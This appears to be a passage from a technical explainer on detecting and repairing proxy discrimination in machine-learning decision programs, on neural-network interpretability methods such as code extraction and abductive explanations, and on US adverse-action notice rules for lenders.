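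A strong association requires the input and Z to predict each other. Suppose the lender received one address code with four values instead of A and B. The code would determine Z, but its association would be only 0.5, because each value of Z leaves two codes possible. Datta and colleagues intend this result, because with enough features, the inputs together can predict almost any trait, and counting everything that predicts Z would flag most models.

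Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds the requirement counterintuitive because a proxy is supposed to predict the trait, not the reverse. Suppose a gym has separate changing rooms for men and women, each with 50 equally popular lockers. A person's locker reveals their sex, but their sex narrows their locker down to 50, so the association would be only 0.15. Datta and colleagues told him that a locker can yield a proxy if the program uses it to work out the room. That answer depends on the program having such a step, and a program that looked up each locker in a table might not.

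### Searching the program

The search algorithm is simple:

1. Take an expression from the program and find every place where it appears.
2. For each combination of those places, split the program there.
3. Measure the association and the influence.
4. Return every split that reaches both thresholds.

Each split the algorithm returns, called a witness, shows where in the program the proxy use occurs. Datta and colleagues prove that the search finds every case that meets their definition and nothing else. The proof doesn't show that the definition covers every kind of indirect discrimination. For example, many expressions might each have too little influence to qualify, even though their combined influence is large.

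The slowest part is usually the influence calculation, because it compares pairs of people. A dataset of 48,000 people has 2.3 billion pairs, so the method uses a random sample of them. The bound Datta and colleagues use implies that about 18,400 pairs are enough to estimate the influence to within 0.01, 95% of the time. Datta and colleagues also save time by skipping people whose inputs never reach the expression.

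The number of splits depends on the kind of model. A decision tree has roughly one per expression. In a linear model, any subset of the terms counts as an expression because the order of addition doesn't matter, so 20 features give about a million subsets. In tests on census data, the running time grew in proportion to the number of records for trees and random forests, and with the square of that number for logistic regression.

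Testing so many expressions on one sample will also produce some associations by chance. Datta and colleagues suggest repeating the search on several divisions of the data and accepting only witnesses that show up often enough. They also describe a significance test for whether an association exists at all, but leave a test of whether it exceeds the threshold to future work.

### Deciding whether a use is acceptable

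Datta and colleagues leave people to decide whether a witness amounts to wrongdoing, and represent those people in the mathematics as a "normative judgment oracle". In a large company, this might be a compliance team with experts in law, ethics and technology. The team would also have to choose the thresholds.

In the loan program, the witness prompts the team to ask why two matching address facts should make someone a better borrower. Feature scores would not prompt that question because they ignore Z. If the refused applicant followed her own case through the program, she would find that she passed the income test but failed the address check, which refuses everyone who shares her value of Z.

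### Repairing the program

If the team rejects a proxy use, a repair algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant. It tries replacing the witness, each expression inside it and, if the witness is the condition of an if-then-else choice, each of the two branches. For each of these expressions, it finds the constant that reduces accuracy the least. It then makes the most accurate replacement that brings the association or the influence down to the threshold, and searches the program again. Each repair shortens the program, so the process eventually ends.

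Replacing the whole address check with "yes" makes the lender approve everyone with high income, while replacing it with "no" makes the lender refuse everyone. Both repairs remove the proxy and change a quarter of all decisions. If the labels match the original decisions, the repairs are equally accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either one.

With ε = 0.5, the algorithm would find a smaller repair, such as replacing only the first B in the check with "yes". This lowers the check's association to 0.21 and changes one-eighth of the decisions, giving loans to people with the same features as the refused applicant. But replacing the same B with "no" lowers the association just as much and changes just as many decisions. The program then refuses high-income applicants with A = B = 1 and still refuses everyone with Z = 1. A repair can therefore meet the thresholds without helping anyone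 in the group it was meant to protect, so someone needs to review the repaired program too.

### The experiments

Datta and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, using decision trees, random forests and linear models. Their longest example predicts whether people have high incomes from about 48,000 US census records, with marital status as the protected trait. They removed marital status before training, but the model used a "relationship" feature that contained nearly the same information. After they removed that too and retrained, the new tree combined age, sex and capital losses into a less obvious proxy, whose association and influence were both 0.1.

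| Purpose of the model | Protected trait | Witness | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding customers with high incomes | Marital status | Age 31 or under, one sex, and capital losses of 1,882.50 or less | Repaired |
| Advertising contraceptives in Indonesia | Religion | Below-average education | Possibly concerning |
| Finding school students who need help | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable |
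| Advertising credit cards to people with student loans | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
| Advertising credit cards to people who already have one | Health | Income of 33,315 or less | Justifiable |

The researchers made these judgements themselves, to illustrate what a compliance team would do. In the contraception and school examples, the algorithm first returned a longer expression, and the researchers then found that one condition in it accounted for most of the association and influence. The longer expression for the students also included the father's education, which would have been harder to defend than study time as a basis for the prediction.

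Datta and colleagues tested the repair algorithm on a proxy they had planted. They trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol use, then inserted the alcohol tree at random positions in the grades tree. The search found the proxy every time, as their proof guarantees. After repair, the share of decisions that stayed the same fell linearly as the influence of the planted proxy rose. This share measures agreement with the old model, not the accuracy of the new predictions. Some repairs changed nothing, because the software they used for training leaves unnecessary branches in its trees.

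In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) apply the same method to discrimination. They searched a tree trained on the census data for proxies for gender and again found the relationship feature, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair left the test on relationship at the top of the tree and replaced a test on education further down, which reduced the relationship test's influence enough to meet the threshold. Datta and colleagues say the ideal solution would have been to remove the gender information from the relationship feature.

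Their second example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven. The city's fire department promoted nobody because too few minority candidates qualified. Its eligibility rule, written as a tree, has one branch for lieutenants and another for captains. The association with race was 0.044 for the whole tree, and 0.051 and 0.060 for the two branches. Datta and colleagues argue that the higher figures for the branches reveal the issue in dispute, since no minority candidate was eligible for promotion to lieutenant. The differences are small, though, and comparing pass rates within each rank would also have revealed that pattern.

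A third dataset, on consumer credit in Japan, includes an expert's rules for granting credit. One rule refuses credit to unemployed, unmarried women, and a comment in the file calls it discriminatory. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the data without gender. The tree's first test, on joblessness, had an association of 0.020 with gender, compared with 0.005 for the whole tree. Both figures are very low, and a lender could argue that joblessness is relevant to repayment.

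### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

It might seem better to define proxy use by a program's behaviour, so that two programs with the same outputs always get the same verdict. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four reasonable conditions:

- Explicit use: if a program receives Z and its output depends on Z, the program uses Z.
- Preprocessing: if a program uses Z, it still uses Z after a change that makes it compute one of its inputs from the others instead of receiving it.
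- Dummy: adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- Independence: if a program's inputs together carry no information about Z, the program doesn't use Z.

The proof needs three yes-or-no facts related in the same way as A, B and Z in the loan example, where any two determine the third but no one of them carries information about another:

1. Take a program that receives A and Z and outputs whether they differ. Its output depends on Z, so it uses Z.
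2. Give the program B as well, without changing what it does. By the dummy condition, it still uses Z.
3. A is 1 exactly when B and Z differ, so the program can compute A from B and Z. By the preprocessing condition, it still uses Z.
4. The program now outputs whether Z differs from "B differs from Z". This always equals B, so Z no longer affects the output, and the dummy condition lets us remove it. A program that only outputs B therefore uses Z.
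5. But B carries no information about Z, so by the independence condition the program doesn't use Z.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying versions of the conditions to the program's text. In the program from step 4, Z appears twice. Replacing it in one place changes the output, so the program uses Z. A program that just outputs B always gives the same answer as the first, but it contains no Z and so doesn't use it.

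A reader can accept the proof and still reject one of its conditions. Someone who cares only about outcomes might reject the explicit use condition, because the program in step 1 always outputs B and so treats both groups alike. Someone who thinks a lender shouldn't consult ethnicity at all would want to keep it.

### The same decisions from a different program

The lender could also write its program as

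if A then (I and B) else (I and not B)

This version makes the same decision as the original in all eight cases, but none of its inner expressions equals Z. I, A and B are each independent of Z. So are "I and B" and "I and not B", because without A neither carries any information about whether A and B match. Only the final decision is associated with Z, at 0.31 bits, or 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1.

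With ε = 0.5, the original program has proxy use and the rewritten one doesn't. With ε lowered to 0.2, both would have it, but the witness for the rewritten program would be the whole program, so the auditor wouldn't know where to look. She could learn as much without the source by comparing the two groups' approval rates.

Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "does not respect semantic equivalence" and call this a necessary consequence of their proof. Their software treats some rewritings as the same program, such as sums with reordered terms, but not trees with a test moved to another level. They also assume that the operator isn't trying to evade the search, and they state in the companion paper that a deliberate adversary can defeat the method.

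An honest lender would probably end up with the version that the search can detect. A typical tree-learning algorithm starts with the test that best predicts the outcome. Here income helps to predict the decision on its own, but neither A nor B does, so the algorithm tests income first and the address check stays in one piece. But if A also had a strong effect of its own in the lender's past cases, the algorithm might test A first and split the check between two branches, and the search would then miss it even though the lender hadn't tried to hide it.

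The auditor can't fix this by searching every equivalent program. A program that only outputs B is harmless by Datta and colleagues' definition, but it gives the same answers as

if (A differs from B) then not A else A

The expression in brackets equals Z, and replacing its result changes the output half the time. If the auditor searched all equivalent programs, they would therefore find a lender at fault for using one address fact that has nothing to do with Z. The auditor could instead consider only rewritings that reorder the same tests. This would flag the rewritten loan program and clear the one that outputs B, but the tests in a large tree can be ordered in a huge number of ways.

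### Is every proxy use discrimination?

Tschantz compares several definitions of proxy discrimination and raises a different concern. Datta and colleagues require that an intermediate result track the trait and affect the output, but they don't ask why the program uses it. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The result is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia would obviously use it, but calling the test a proxy for race seems odd. Under Datta and colleagues' method, someone would have to recognise this and approve the use.

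Some researchers instead ask whether a program uses a feature because it stands in for the trait. One test is to retrain the model with the trait included and see whether it relies less on the suspected proxy. Tschantz points out that this test can mislead when the proxy and the trait predict the outcome equally well. The loan example has this problem. If the lender's algorithm received Z, it would probably use Z in place of the address check, because one test would replace two. It would do so whether the past decisions were based on ethnicity or on some legitimate reason for comparing the two address facts.

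The answer also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with the trait worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. An auditor who measured association in the wrong population could miss a proxy or find one that doesn't matter.

Tschantz concludes that attempts to define, catch and eliminate proxy discrimination as such may misuse the concept. A narrow definition would leave out much of what people mean by the term, while a broad one would rule out almost all classification. This is a good argument against treating a witness as proof of discrimination, but a weaker one against using witnesses to decide what people should examine, as Datta and colleagues do.

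### Linear regression

Splitting a program into expressions works poorly for linear regression. Suppose a model adds two features, u = Z + N and v = −2N, where Z and N are independent and have equal variance. The squared correlation with Z is 1/2 for u, 0 for v, and 1/2 for the model's output. But u + v/2 is exactly Z, and no selection of whole terms would reveal this.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore allow any fraction of each term. For a model β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is

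P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

The association is the squared correlation between P and Z, and the influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's output. In the example above, the hidden component has an association of 1 and an influence of 1/2. Influence can exceed 1 because large terms may cancel in the full model.

There are infinitely many components, so Yeom and colleagues search them geometrically, representing each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance. The association between P and Z is the squared cosine of the angle between their arrows. All components with enough association lie inside a cone around Z's arrow or around the opposite arrow, and the most influential one is the longest. Finding the longest arrow exactly can be hard, so they also solve an easier problem that overestimates its length. If even the overestimate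 is below the threshold, the model has no proxy; if it is above, the model may or may not have one.

This definition depends only on the model's weights, not on how someone writes the sum. An outsider could usually work out those weights by running the model on one well-chosen input per feature, so the method hardly needs the source. The definition avoids the impossibility proof because it fails the preprocessing condition. For example, a model that computes w − Z has −Z as a component. If w always equals r + Z, substituting r + Z for w leaves only r, and the proxy disappears.

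Yeom and colleagues tested the method on two sets of policing data, and each search took less than a second. The first was Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The researchers didn't have the model itself, so they fitted a linear regression to its scores for 290,085 people. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.02, the highest influence was 0.23. Among those with an association of at least 0.05, the highest was below 0.01. This fits the creator's claim that the model avoids variables that could lead to discrimination. However, the regression explained only about 80% of the variation in the scores, so the real model could contain proxies that the regression lacks.

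The method also lets users exempt one variable whose use is justified. A proxy is then excused if it stops being a proxy without that variable, unless it tracks the trait much better than the variable does. When Yeom and colleagues exempted gang membership from the Chicago search, no remaining component had an association with race above 0.033.

The second dataset covers 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates from 90 variables, none of which directly measured race. The protected trait was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions. The single variable most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one variable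 made little difference, because related variables still formed proxies nearly as strong.

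## What if the program is a neural network?

The text of a decision tree contains the tests that lead to a decision. If the lender replaced its tree with a neural network, the program's text would contain almost nothing about lending. For a network with three internal units, it could be as short as this:

1. Multiply the features by a table of weights, W.
2. Replace any negative results with 0.
3. Multiply what remains by a second list of weights, v, and add up.
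4. Approve the loan if the total is above 1/2.

With suitable numbers in W and v, this network makes exactly the same decisions as the loan tree:

h₁ = max(0, A − B)

h₂ = max(0, B − A)

h₃ = max(0, I)

output = h₃ − h₁ − h₂

If the two −1s in v became 0s, the lender would approve everyone with high income, but the four lines of program text would stay the same. The rule for approving loans is in the weights, which come from training.

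Much larger networks also have short descriptions. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in a few lines of mathematics. Those lines are the same whether the model has a thousand parameters or a billion.

Reading the weights directly rarely helps. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) note that trained weights usually look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. In the loan network, for example, we could double the weights that feed h₁ and halve the weight on its result without changing any decision.

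The search for proxy use still works in principle, since a network is made of arithmetic and comparisons. Neither h₁ nor h₂ is a strong proxy for Z, with an association of only 0.21 each, but h₁ + h₂ equals Z exactly and has an influence of 1/4 on the decision. The search can try every combination of three units, while a layer of 4,096 units has more than 10¹²⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to try.

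### Measuring the effect of internal units

One response is to treat the network's internal calculations as the program and measure how much each unit matters. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, split a network at a chosen layer into a part h, which computes the layer's values, and a part g, which turns those values into the output. (Datta and Fredrikson, who developed the search for proxy use, also worked on this method.) The influence of unit j is a slope:

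influence of j = the average of ∂g/∂zⱼ over a chosen group of inputs, where zⱼ is the unit's value

The group can be a single image, all images of one class, or the whole dataset. The user also chooses which output to explain. For a photograph of a sports car, Leino and colleagues first asked which units raised the network's score for "sports car". The top two units responded to a wheel and the side of the car. When the researchers instead asked about the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the hard top.

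Slopes alone can't show which unit caused a particular decision. In the loan network, the slopes for every applicant are −1 for h₁, −1 for h₂ and +1 for h₃. The refused applicant has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Switching off h₁ would get her the loan, but switching off h₂ would change nothing because h₂ is already 0.

Leino and colleagues therefore also switched off units in VGG16, a large image network. When they removed units in order of influence, the score for the predicted class fell faster than when they removed pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients. A ranking of units averaged over a whole class worked almost as well as one made for the particular image. This was not true of pixels, probably because a feature such as a wheel can appear anywhere in a photograph.

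In another test, they kept only the most influential units in a layer of 4,096 and switched off the rest. As few as 1% of the units were enough to recognise a class as well as the full network did. When they instead kept the units with the highest average values, they needed at least half.

Leino and colleagues describe such a small set of units as the "essence" of what the network learnt about a class. However, the best sets behave differently from the full network. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaws in the test, and the best reduced version recognised 71%. The two therefore disagree on at least 57% of the chainsaw images, so the reduced version can't explain why the full network missed so many.

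Researchers who look for circuits extend the idea to the connections between layers. A circuit is a small part of the network that still produces a particular behaviour after they cut the other connections. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that circuits are usually tied to inputs of one length and form. For example, a model that copies a string with no repeated letters chooses the next letter by finding the current letter in the original and copying the one after it. The current letter could be anywhere in the original, so a circuit needs connections to every position, whereas a program can describe the step in one line.

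### Explanations with a guarantee

The weights can also be used to prove something about a decision. An abductive explanation is a set of the query's features that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. For a model f and a query x, a set of features S is an abductive explanation if

- f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x for the features in S, and
- no smaller set contained in S also guarantees the output.

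For the refused applicant, the only such set is {A, B}. With A = 1 and B = 0, the network rejects her application at any income. Neither address fact is enough alone, because an applicant with I = 1, A = 1 and B = 1 gets the loan. She therefore learns that earning more wouldn't help, which her Shapley values don't show.

A constraint solver, software that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, can find an abductive explanation from the weights:

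1. Write each unit as a condition, such as h₁ = max(0, A − B), and fix all the applicant's features.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver for an input that gets a different decision.
3. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again. If it proves that none exists, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat for the other features.

When income is free, h₁ is still 1 and h₂ is still 0, so the output is at most 1 − 1 = 0 and no approval is possible. Freeing A or B lets the solver find an approved applicant, so both stay in the explanation.

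The result is a set of features, as in a feature-based explanation, but the guarantee comes from the model's code and weights. Someone who could only run the model would have to test every combination of the free features to be sure, which would take over a billion runs with thirty yes-or-no features free.

A guaranteed explanation can still be incomplete. An applicant with I = 0, A = 1 and B = 0 has two abductive explanations, {I} and {A, B}. The lender could truthfully give her only the smaller one, that her low income was enough for a refusal. That explanation leaves out the proxy, the address check, which would lead to a refusal even if her income rose.

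*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) summarises how hard these sets are to compute. The problem is NP-hard in general, so every known algorithm can take impractically long as the model grows. Decision trees and some other simple models have fast algorithms. Random forests don't, but solvers often find explanations for them quickly in practice.

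Another problem is that even the smallest abductive explanation may have too many features for a person to follow. For an approved applicant with I = A = B = 1, the explanation needs all three features, so it repeats her whole application.

One way to shorten an explanation is to accept some error:

error of S = the probability that f(z) ≠ f(x) for a random input z that matches x on the features in S

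For the refused applicant, {A, B} has an error of 0 and {A} has an error of 1/4. The empty set also has an error of 1/4, because the lender approves a quarter of all applicants. Knowing only about A would therefore tell her nothing. Finding the best short set can be harder than finding one with a full guarantee. Koriche and colleagues report that it is NP-hard even for a decision tree, and that modern solvers cannot do it for models written as general logical circuits.

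Their own method runs the model on a sample of inputs and has a solver find the short if-then rule that best fits the results, without proving that the rule holds for every input. In their experiments, these rules were more precise than those from Anchors, an established method of the same type. An outsider could use this method because it doesn't need the weights, but the sample may miss a rare input that breaks the rule.

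### Programs that imitate a model

Some researchers produce a program as the explanation. The simplest way is to treat the model as a black box and write a program that gives similar answers. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016) proposed this for single decisions. The method works like LIME, by the same three researchers, but it fits a short program instead of a linear model to the altered copies of the query.

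Their prototype builds programs from features, numbers, simple arithmetic, "and", "or", "not" and if-then-else choices. The programs can't have loops and must have fewer than eight elements. The prototype searches by making random changes to a program, and it becomes less likely to accept changes that make the program worse as the search goes on.

Singh and colleagues tried the prototype on a decision tree that predicted whether patients would return to hospital. For one patient, the program was correct except that it assumed the patient was alive. The researchers could spot this mistake because they could read the tree and compare the program with it. With a neural network, they would have no readable original to check against. The paper gives examples of this kind and leaves a thorough evaluation to future work.

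Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Why did you do that?*, also wrote programs from a model's answers. They probed a neural network trained to follow simple traffic rules in a simulated car, and built a logic program from the most informative answers. A whole model is harder to imitate when its behaviour is more complex. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) warns that sets of rules fitted to a whole model are often inaccurate, too simple, or too complex to read.

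One can count how often an imitation agrees with the model, but even perfect agreement doesn't show that the two work the same way. Suppose an auditor used the program "approve if I = 1 and A = B" to imitate the lender that looks up its decisions in a table. If she searched the imitation for proxy use, she would find a step that the lender's program doesn't contain.

The auditor could also make the opposite mistake. If an imitation of the lender's original tree split the address check between two branches, the auditor would miss a step that the original tree does contain. Both imitations are useful for predicting decisions, but an auditor looking for proxy use has to examine the program that makes the decisions.

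### Training a network that converts to code

If the network itself can be converted to readable code, there is no risk of a false imitation. Friedman and colleagues did this by restricting what a transformer can learn.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input. Parts called attention heads move information between positions, and small networks transform the numbers at each position. Normally, every part adds its results to the same list, so the results get mixed. In Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs, each result has its own named variable. An attention head either copies a value from a position that satisfies a learnt rule or counts the positions that satisfy it. The small networks become lookup tables.

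Gradient-based training needs smooth changes, so the network starts with a mixture of the available choices for each part and gradually settles on one. After training, software translates the network into Python code that gives identical outputs.

Friedman and colleagues tested seven tasks, with at most 8 tokens per input, or 16 for the two bracket-matching tasks. Accuracy was above 99% on five tasks, 98.4% on a harder counting task, and only 75.7% on ranking tokens by how often they appear. On longer inputs and larger vocabularies, accuracy fell faster than for ordinary transformers, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

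The programs can also be hard to follow. One that sorted short lists was about 300 lines long, not counting the weights used to choose the final answer. It relied on many rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling the first places in the list.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) retested the method on nine tasks. Earlier work had measured accuracy per token, so an answer with one wrong digit still earned most of the credit. Lee and colleagues also counted how many answers were completely right.

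| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often each token appears | 100% | 100% |
| Checking two kinds of brackets | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking tokens by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

These are the best models for each task. Lee and colleagues later raised the scores to 76.3% for addition and 84.2% for addition with hints by changing the training data and other settings.

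They also found that converting a network to code can change what it does. At one point during training, an addition network got 90.5% of answers completely right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2% right. The network was still using mixtures of choices, which the program couldn't reproduce. The code is therefore identical only to the final network, after all the choices have settled.

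The counting program had a bug even though it scored perfectly. Lee and colleagues used a constraint solver to look for inputs that the program would get wrong, and it returned a list of seven 4s. The right answer at each position is 7, but the program answered 6. The code showed that the program counted the 4s correctly but could only give answers from 1 to 6, because no training example had needed a 7.

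To see how common such errors were, they ran a second counting model on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values drawn from six symbols, and it failed on 42. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained, all five new models passed on every input. This proves that the models are correct on inputs of up to seven values, but they could still fail on longer ones. Such checks take too much computation to use on large sets of possible inputs.

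The ranking task shows that a readable program can still depend heavily on weights that aren't readable. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have answered 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced how it chose the second token. Before the program used one of its counts, 3 was just ahead of 4, with a score of 15.89 to 15.80. The program correctly counted four 4s, but the learnt weights on that count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, which put 4 ahead. Anyone can follow this arithmetic, but they can't tell from the code why the weights have those values. The researchers explained particular errors this way, but they didn't recover the program's full method for ranking tokens.

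### Extracting code from small networks

Other methods begin with a network that nobody designed to be converted. Michaud and colleagues extracted Python from recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and store what they need in a set of numbers called the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Train many networks and find a very small one that gets every test answer right.
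2. Simplify its weights without changing its behaviour.
3. Group its hidden states and work out which bits or whole numbers they represent.
4. Find short formulas for how these bits or numbers change with each new item.

For the third step, suppose a hidden value is always close to 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The program can then store k instead of the hidden value.

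In a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight groups, which two bits can represent. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. In the extracted formulas, the digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. This is the binary version of the method children learn for adding by hand.

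Whether the code is readable often depends on the simplification step. For the task of summing the last five numbers, the simplified program stores the five numbers and adds them. The unsimplified version uses starting values such as 198 and 483 and updates each variable from several others.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Recurrent networks had already learnt all 62 perfectly, so the failures came from extracting the code. Some networks were too noisy for the grouping step, while others, such as those that found the most common number, used quantities that varied continuously. The networks were also tiny, with hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers.

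For comparison, the language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for 30 of the tasks when given examples of inputs and outputs. Those programs don't explain the networks, because GPT-4 Turbo received no information about how the networks worked.

Michaud and colleagues also proved that their extracted addition program works for binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't guarantee that the network would always get the right answer, because the program uses exact bits while the network uses approximate values, and small errors could build up over a long input.

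In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) combine this method with restricted training. In their Discrete Transformer, each attention head can pick out only one earlier value, and each small network usually receives just two numbers. They test whether a head follows a simple pattern, such as always looking one step back, and search for a formula that fits each small network's inputs and outputs. They report results comparable to MIPS on the tasks both methods can handle, and can also extract programs that use continuous quantities.

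### Extracting code from ordinary transformers

Huang and colleagues worked with small transformers of up to four layers, trained in the usual way. They first proved that such a network can be rewritten exactly as a program if a rescaling step in each layer can use a constant scale. The first version of the program can be very long because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines.

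They then use a technique from research on circuits to remove lines that hardly affect the output, and replace learnt tables with simple operations where possible. This reduced the program from 16 million lines to three, which count each character and choose the most frequent one. The program for a one-layer model of the same task shrank from 56 lines to three.

An extraction counted as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, the short program gave the same answer as the network at every position that mattered. Success depended heavily on whether the network had learnt a general method. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

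| Type of task | Networks that also worked on longer inputs | Networks that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |

Huang and colleagues conclude that networks often learn simple programs when they generalise, and that the others probably use tangled methods with no short program to find. The evidence supports the first conclusion well for these small tasks. The second is less certain, because an extraction can also fail for technical reasons. For example, the method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but failed for three because the rescaling step couldn't be made constant.

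A program that meets the 90% threshold could still be wrong about one input in ten, so anyone using it to explain a single decision would need to check that it agrees with the network on that input. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, though parts of it might be.

### Imitating parts of a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to describe such parts one at a time. They recorded which words each attention head in four language models attended to as the models processed simple stories. They gave another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest patterns and asked it to write Python programs that would reproduce the patterns from the text alone. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads cost about $150.

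They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

overlap = the sum of the smaller of each pair of weights / the sum of the larger of each pair

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program gives them 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), and 79% for a larger Llama model (3 billion parameters).

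These programs are imitations, even though the researchers had full access to the models. A real head takes numbers computed by earlier layers as its input, while the program takes the words. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program written for another head. That is fine for describing where a head attends, but it gives reason to doubt that the program describes how the head works.

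Hayes and colleagues therefore also replaced the real patterns in the models with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with those the programs matched best, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Replacing up to 30 to 40% had no significant effect on several multiple-choice tests. Using programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by over 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced.

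A small loss of performance after replacing a head with a program is good evidence for the program only if the head was doing something useful. In TinyLlama, switching off the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs, so success with those heads is weak evidence. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, replacing heads with programs did less harm than switching them off at every level tested. Even in these models, the code determined only which tokens each head attended to, and the model's learnt weights still determined what information the head passed on.

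## Which of these explanations do laws ask for?

In the United States and the European Union, a lender that refuses someone credit may have to explain why, mainly by telling them which facts about them affected the decision. Feature-based explanations come closest to doing this. A copy of the source code or a list of training records would not normally be enough, although regulators can sometimes demand both.

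### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit or worsen the terms of an existing account. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the detailed rules. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to send an adverse action notice, which must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, so the lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

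The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant wouldn't understand its connection with repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the length was too short. Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though the interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

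The interpretation suggests two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two can give different answers. Take an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 80:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
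|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 27 | 22 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The applicant's main problem is her time in the job under the first method, which puts her 12 points short, and her income under the second, which puts her 15 points short. A notice has room for both reasons here, but if the scorecard had 30 factors, the reasons she saw could depend on the method.

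Both methods need points for each factor, which a decision tree doesn't produce. In the loan example, the lender could instead use Shapley values and give the refused applicant the two address facts as reasons, since only they had negative scores. That notice would probably meet the rule because the program did consider both facts, but she wouldn't learn that they matter only in combination.

The accuracy requirement rules out scores that assign importance to a feature the program never reads, because a lender relying on them might give an applicant a false reason. A lender may therefore have to examine its program to be sure which factors the program used, even though the notice lists only features.

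A list of training records would not meet the rule, because the program used the applicant's income and address to refuse her. The five past cases in her leaf had their effect earlier, during training. Sending her the whole program wouldn't be enough either, because she would have to find the principal reasons herself.

In a circular first released in September 2023, the CFPB (2024) applied these rules to complex models. It gave the example of an algorithm that refused someone because of her profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague a reason, even if the lender saw profession as a guide to future earnings. The agency also said that lenders had the same duties when they used models they didn't understand. On 12 May 2025, it withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal removed the examples but left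 the regulation and its official interpretation in place.

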